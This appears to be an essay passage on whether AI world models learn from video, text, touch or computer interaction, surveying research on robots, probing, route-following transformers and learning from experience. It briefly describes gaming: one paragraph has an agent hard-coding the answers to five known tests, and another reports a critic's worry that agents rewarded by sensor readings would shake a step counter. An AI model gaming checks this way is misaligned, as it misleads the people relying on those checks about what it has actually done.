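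In another test, MVP, a model answers the same question about two nearly identical videos, for which the correct answers differ. It gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Assran and colleagues connected their encoder to a language model and scored 44.5%. Benno Krojer and colleagues, who created the test, reported 92.9% for people. If a model's answers to the two videos were independent, a score of 44.5% would mean it answered correctly about two-thirds of the time on each.

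These results are from 2025, so the best models may do better now. But they show that a model can learn from a million hours of video, guide a robot arm in an unfamiliar room and still make mistakes about physical events that hardly any adult would make.

### Why the models fall short

A robot or video model can fail to learn a fact because its inputs didn't contain the information, because it had too little experience, or because its training didn't reward getting that fact right. An experimenter can test these explanations separately by changing only the inputs, only the amount of experience, or only the training objective.

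The clearest case of missing information is the position of V-JEPA 2's camera. The system had to infer from the image which way was "forward" for the arm, but the arm's base was often out of view, which made the direction ambiguous. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. The system could have found the direction through its existing interface by making a small test movement and observing which way the gripper shifted in the image, but the planner used only the current frame and gripper state.

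Adding a sensor is a more direct test. Roberto Calandra and colleagues (2017), in *The Feeling of Success*, recorded more than 9,000 attempts to grasp objects with a gripper that had a camera-based touch sensor on each finger. Networks given both touch and vision were substantially better at predicting whether a grasp would hold than networks given vision alone. Vision alone may not show how firmly the fingers are pressing. A touch sensor can also be simple. Zhao-Heng Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Rotating Without Seeing*, trained a robot hand in simulation to turn objects using sensors that reported only contact or no contact. The hand could then turn real objects without a camera.

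Depth may be another missing input. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* lists errors in judging depth among the main causes of failure. A depth camera might prevent some of them, but no one has compared the robots' success with and without one. The XArm in *DayDreamer* had a depth camera and the UR5 did not, but their speeds, objects and bins also differed.

People watch the same test videos in MVP and answer correctly, so missing information in the videos can't explain the gap. But people also have experience that video doesn't provide, including years of touching and lifting things.

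If more data of the same kind fixes a failure, the cause was too little experience. The XArm had trained after sunset, and its performance collapsed when strong sunlight first fell across the bins. It recovered after about five more hours of practice with the same sensors, reward and algorithm. Its earlier model could fit the night-time data without separating the objects from the lighting.

The effect of the training objective is harder to isolate. Garrido and colleagues found that models trained to predict pixels did much worse on intuitive physics than V-JEPA, which predicts representations. This suggests that the objective matters, although the models also differed in other ways. In *DayDreamer*, when one of the UR5's imagined futures was decoded into images, an orange ball turned green. The reward was the same for every ball, and a few pixels of the wrong colour add little to the reconstruction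 error, so training only weakly penalised the model for changing a ball's colour. More hours of practice might have corrected this without a change of objective.

A robot's failure at a task is weak evidence about what its world model contains, because the main problem may be the planner. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, a robot using a detailed model could not move a cup from a single photograph. With the same model, it succeeded in 70% of attempts once another model set intermediate targets. The detailed model could already predict the short movements that the task required, but without those targets the planner could not find the right sequence.

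## Can text or a computer screen replace eyes and hands?

The thermostat could never determine whether a bad wall or an open window cooled the third floor at night. A program that reads the caretaker's log might find the answer in one line, "Third-floor window left ajar again". Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, so that line holds a few dozen bits. Text carries little information, but it can include the answer when someone has looked at the window and written down what they saw.

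Let W stand for the facts about the world, E for what the writers of some text experienced, X for the text, and M for a model trained on nothing else. If the world affects the text only through its writers, the data-processing inequality gives:

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; X) ≤ I(W; E)

In self-play chess, the moves take the place of X and the middle term is zero. For text, the middle term can be very large, and a model trained on the work of millions of writers can contain more information about the world than any one of them could provide. But the model is limited to what the writers noticed, got right and bothered to write down. For example, people rarely mention that a dog has four legs, because nearly all dogs do (Bender and Koller, 2020, *Climbing towards NLU*).

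### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They use "form" for the marks on a page or the sounds of speech, and "meaning" for the relation between those expressions and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to convey about a window. The training text contains only the expressions, without the things they relate to.

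In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is so good at statistics that it learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O can't tell which objects "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it couldn't build the catapult. It sends back "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A takes this as a sensible answer. Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but O has no useful advice. According to Bender and Koller, more eavesdropping wouldn't have helped, because people always have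 new things to say and O would need to memorize infinitely many replies.

They are right that O couldn't pick out a coconut, because the messages fit any world that would have produced them, just as the thermostat's readings fit the tank. But by Dennett's comparison with code-breaking, fewer worlds fit a longer text, and the two islanders' messages contain very little text compared with the internet.

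It is less clear that O couldn't help with the bear, because advice consists of words. If earlier messages covered how to sharpen sticks and what frightens bears, O could combine them without having seen a stick or a bear. O also wouldn't need to memorize replies if it could find a compact rule that generates them, much as Othello-GPT keeps track of the board instead of memorizing games. When Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, which shows that a system can do so without having encountered a bear. This doesn't refute the argument about pure form, since most of these chatbots also train on images and on people's ratings of their answers.

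A second thought experiment supposes that we train a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without any record of what happens when the programs run, and then test whether it can work out a program's output. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous because the training data lack the information needed. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some meaning from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. That condition seems too strong. A model trained to predict text has to predict the expected outputs too, and it will do so better if it can calculate them, even if its developers did nothing to help it recognize unit tests.

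### How much has a four-year-old seen?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a different case against text, that it contains too little data. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimates that a large language model trains on 10¹³ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he puts the flow through the optic nerves at 20 million bytes per second:

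16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has received 58 times as much data as the text training set contains. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumed rate of visual input. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) breaks this rate down as ten bytes per second for each of the million nerve fibres in each eye. LeCun has since lowered the rate per fibre to one byte per second, as anneliesgamble reports in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in his new company. Training sets have also grown. He now puts the text and the child's visual data at about 10¹⁴ bytes each, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

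*Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists measurements from guinea pig and rabbit retinas, where each output cell sent about 2 to 21 bits per second. LeCun's current figure of 8 bits falls in this range, and his earlier figure of 80 was well above it. Even the lower figure may be too high, because *The restless brain*, a neuroscience review, gives far lower totals for human vision.

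| Source of the rate | Bytes per second | Bytes in 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2024 estimate | 20,000,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| LeCun's later estimate | 2,000,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| *The restless brain*, leaving the retina | 125,000 | 7 × 10¹² |
| *The restless brain*, reaching the input layer of the visual cortex | 1,250 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

By the last of these estimates, a large training set holds over a thousand times as much data as the child's cortex has received through the eyes.

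The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, objected that language is already highly compressed. According to Le's summary, LeCun considers video's redundancy an advantage, because a network learns by predicting one part of its data from another. These points are compatible, since repetition adds no information about the world but can make patterns much easier for a limited learner to find.

Blind children learn to talk, reason and plan without any of the visual data, so the totals in the table can't be a requirement for intelligence. In *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Brodsky quotes LeCun as saying that "for blind children, it's touch", but gives no estimate of how much data touch provides. His better argument doesn't use these numbers. LeCun says that we imagine the results of our actions when we build or grasp something, and that little of this knowledge has to do with language.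 He also accepts that the necessary experience could come from a simulation instead of the physical world.

### Places, dates and colours

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 language models the names of thousands of places and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the network's activity. The probes' predictions for places they hadn't trained on formed a recognizable map of the world, but they did much worse within New York City. Similar probes could also estimate when historical figures lived and when newspapers published particular headlines.

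The researchers fitted each probe, a weighted sum of the network's activity, to the true coordinates of places. The fitting set the map's scale and compass directions, but the arrangement of the places came from the network's activity. If that activity didn't encode Lyon's position between Paris and Marseille, the probe would have had no basis for placing Lyon there. But the result doesn't show that the model uses this map to answer questions, or that it could plan a journey.

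Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison for colour. They compared the representations of colour words in models trained on text with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The two matched to a significant extent, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. The way people use colour words in text therefore carries information about which colours resemble one another.

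Such a model still couldn't tell from a camera's readings which patch is red, because nothing has connected the words to the readings. If the colours formed a perfectly even ring, we could rotate all the names by the same amount without changing any of the relations between them, much as we could rescale the thermostat's temperatures. But real colours are less symmetrical. The most vivid yellow, for example, is much lighter than the most vivid blue. So a system with a lot of text and a lot of unlabelled photographs might match words to colours by comparing how the words relate in the text with how the colours relate in the photographs.

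Bender and Koller discuss a similar idea, programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. They acknowledge that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They answer that accurate translation might not require understanding. This preserves their definition of meaning, but they also concede by it that structure alone can connect two sets of symbols.

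### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind learn about colour mostly from what others say. In 2019, the psychologists Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 of them, and two groups of sighted people, to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour and to order them by size. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed on everything except colour.

This was surprising, because sighted people find an animal's colour easier to describe than its shape or texture. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Their answers suggested that they instead worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. This works well for texture, since most mammals have fur, but it rarely reveals whether a mammal is grey or brown.

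Kim, Bedny and colleagues found in 2021 that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations, for example that a stop sign's colour serves a purpose. Conversation had apparently taught the blind participants how colour works more reliably than it had taught them the colours of particular objects.

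These results show that language can provide much of what a missing sense would. But unlike a text-only model during training, the participants had hands and ears and could ask questions, so the results don't show that language could replace all the senses.

### A model that loses its place

A probe can find many correct facts in a model without showing that they fit together. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, using routes through Manhattan, which the data represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn.

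Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, but this is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. Any column with space is a legal move, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time. The researchers therefore also tested coherence. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model of the streets should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different places, the model should allow some continuation after one that it doesn't allow after the other.

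The table compares a model trained on shortest routes with one trained on random walks. The coherence score is measured on pairs of routes to the same place, and a perfect map would score 1. The last three columns show the share of valid routes when the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Coherence | No detours | 10% of turns replaced | 75% of turns replaced |
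|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

When Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, the result had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. GPT-4 had a similar weakness in puzzles about where three people were sitting. It solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full seating arrangement, but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike.

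Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and concluded instead that the network contains a good map and uses it. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the activity to represent a different intersection, one step from the taxi's destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the correct turn for the new position, compared with 8% after edits that used random intersections.

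Beckmann and colleagues found that most of the illegal turns happened because the network no longer represented its position correctly. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. After many turns, if the destination is still far away, the pattern for the true position can become so weak that others interfere with it. This was very rare in training but more common in the tests. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The success rate under a severe form of detour rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so better tracking fixed only part of the problem.

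Other designs also help. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that adding layers substantially improved performance on the Manhattan task, while widening them hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues found that a much narrower network of the same depth as the original succeeded in 77.5% of the severe detours.

Their defence doesn't cover the model trained on shortest routes, from which they could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections. The routes an agent experiences can matter as much as its input channel, since a driver who always takes the best route never learns where the other streets lead. The random walks also followed a digital street map, so what the network learned about Manhattan depended on people having already surveyed it.

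### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts the positions of planets would learn Newton's law of gravity. They gave the trained network a small amount of data about a new task and examined how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have been able to predict the correct forces on planets after seeing a few examples.

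The network predicted orbits very accurately but failed this test. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that no gravitational forces emerged in the network's internal representations, even after training on 20 billion tokens. The paper compares such prediction to Kepler's geometry, which describes how planets move without explaining why.

An isolated planet keeps tracing the same ellipse, so a network can predict its next position by continuing the curve. The observations did contain information about gravity, since three positions give an estimate of acceleration, but the network could predict the next position without representing the force. It would have needed something like a force to predict the planet's path if the star suddenly lost half its mass. *From Kepler to Newton* investigates how a network's inductive biases, its built-in leanings towards some kinds of solution, affect which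 of these models it learns.

The orbit experiment shows that a model can predict a stream of data accurately without having learned the laws behind it. It doesn't show that large language models lack Newtonian physics. The models of 2026 can reproduce Newton's law and calculate with it, because people have written about it at length.

### What an agent can check from a computer

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to operate computers. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, announced in January 2025, receives screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. Other agents work in a browser or in a terminal, where they type commands and read the results. A 1,920-by-1,080-pixel screenshot holds up to 50 million bits, and a click on one of its pixels carries up to 21 bits.

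| Interface | Observations | Actions | What the agent can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Output, error messages, files | Commands, changes to code | What a program does and how long it takes |
| Browser | Text or images of web pages | Clicks, typing, searches | How a website responds |
| Desktop | Screenshots | Mouse movements, keystrokes | How applications behave together |

Computers are unusually good places to experiment. The agent can change one line of a program, run the program again and see the effect. It can often restore the system to an earlier state, which gives it the reset that Angluin's algorithm needs and a robot in a building lacks. But it can't take back an email or undo a payment, and a website may have changed by the next visit.

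Suppose the agent reads that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 50. The first values are 41, 43, 47 and 53, all prime, so the claim looks plausible. The agent writes a short program to test every case and finds that the formula fails at n = 40, where it gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. The agent can confirm this with one multiplication, even if many web pages repeat the claim.

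Suppose the agent reads in an inventory that the stone propping open the third-floor window weighs 2.3 kilos. From a photograph with a ruler in it, the agent might estimate the stone's volume at 900 cubic centimetres. A stone that size would weigh about 2.4 kilos if it were granite, but less than one if it were pumice. A physics simulation can't verify the weight, because its answer would depend on the density the agent entered. More documents may not help either. If the inventory is right nine times in ten, a hundred documents copied from it still leave a one in ten chance that the weight is wrong.

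The agent could email the caretaker and ask for the stone's weight. The reply would be new evidence, but the agent would have to trust that the caretaker had weighed the stone and not guessed. A photograph of the stone on scales would be more reliable. Internet-connected scales would give the agent its own sensor, but someone would still have to put the stone on them. The office robot could lift the stone and measure the load on its motors. It would also rely on accurate instruments, but it could test them on objects of known weight.

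Training on a computer favours the facts that the agent can check there. LeCun and Manyika (2026) point out in *Learning Abstractions* that a computer can run and check a model's output if it is a program or a mathematical proof, whereas most other answers need a human judge. Even these checks can reward the wrong thing. If a program only has to pass five known tests, an agent can write one that stores the five expected answers and learn nothing about the problem.

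LeCun told anneliesgamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. GPT-6 Astra's program that modelled the maze guards' patrols is a counterexample, at least in simple environments. LeCun might reply that such a system is no longer a pure language model, as he says of language models that search through many candidate answers. His claim would then be easier to defend but less relevant to the agents people now build.

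### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. They want agents that learn over months or years, act through computers and instruments as well as conversation, and find ways of reasoning that people haven't used. They also want rewards to come from the measured consequences of an agent's actions. For example, the reward for a cake recipe would come from someone who has eaten the cake, because an expert who only reads the recipe can only score how they expect the cake to turn out.

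One proposed example is a health agent connected to devices that record a person's sleep and activity over many months. It could suggest an earlier bedtime and measure whether the person sleeps longer. A model trained on medical articles could only describe what usually happens. The agent can test its suggestions because it has a new sensor and a person who carries them out, so the proposal changes the agent's inputs and outputs as well as how it learns.

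In *Entry #3*, Sans accuses the essay of dismissing profound challenges and using highly speculative terms. The criticism is partly fair, because much of the evidence for learning from experience comes from areas where results can be checked quickly and easily. In *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, Crouse (2025) links the proposal to AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. A proof checker reliably verifies proofs in a closed environment, but nobody has an equivalent for a person's health, and each trial of a new bedtime takes at least a night.

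Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 that the kind of rewards Silver and Sutton describe would train agents to pursue goals that nobody wants. The sensors are part of the problem. A step counter responds to shaking as well as walking, so an agent rewarded for high readings has as much reason to learn about shaking as about walking. Additional sensors, such as a heart-rate monitor, would help distinguish the two, but only if the reward also depended on those sensors.

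Learning from experience alone could also be extremely slow. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Brodsky that people took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, and had to develop new concepts and mathematics to do it. An agent that has read the equations can skip most of that work. It still needs instruments to test them, but it can do so in an afternoon with a coil, a magnet and a voltmeter.
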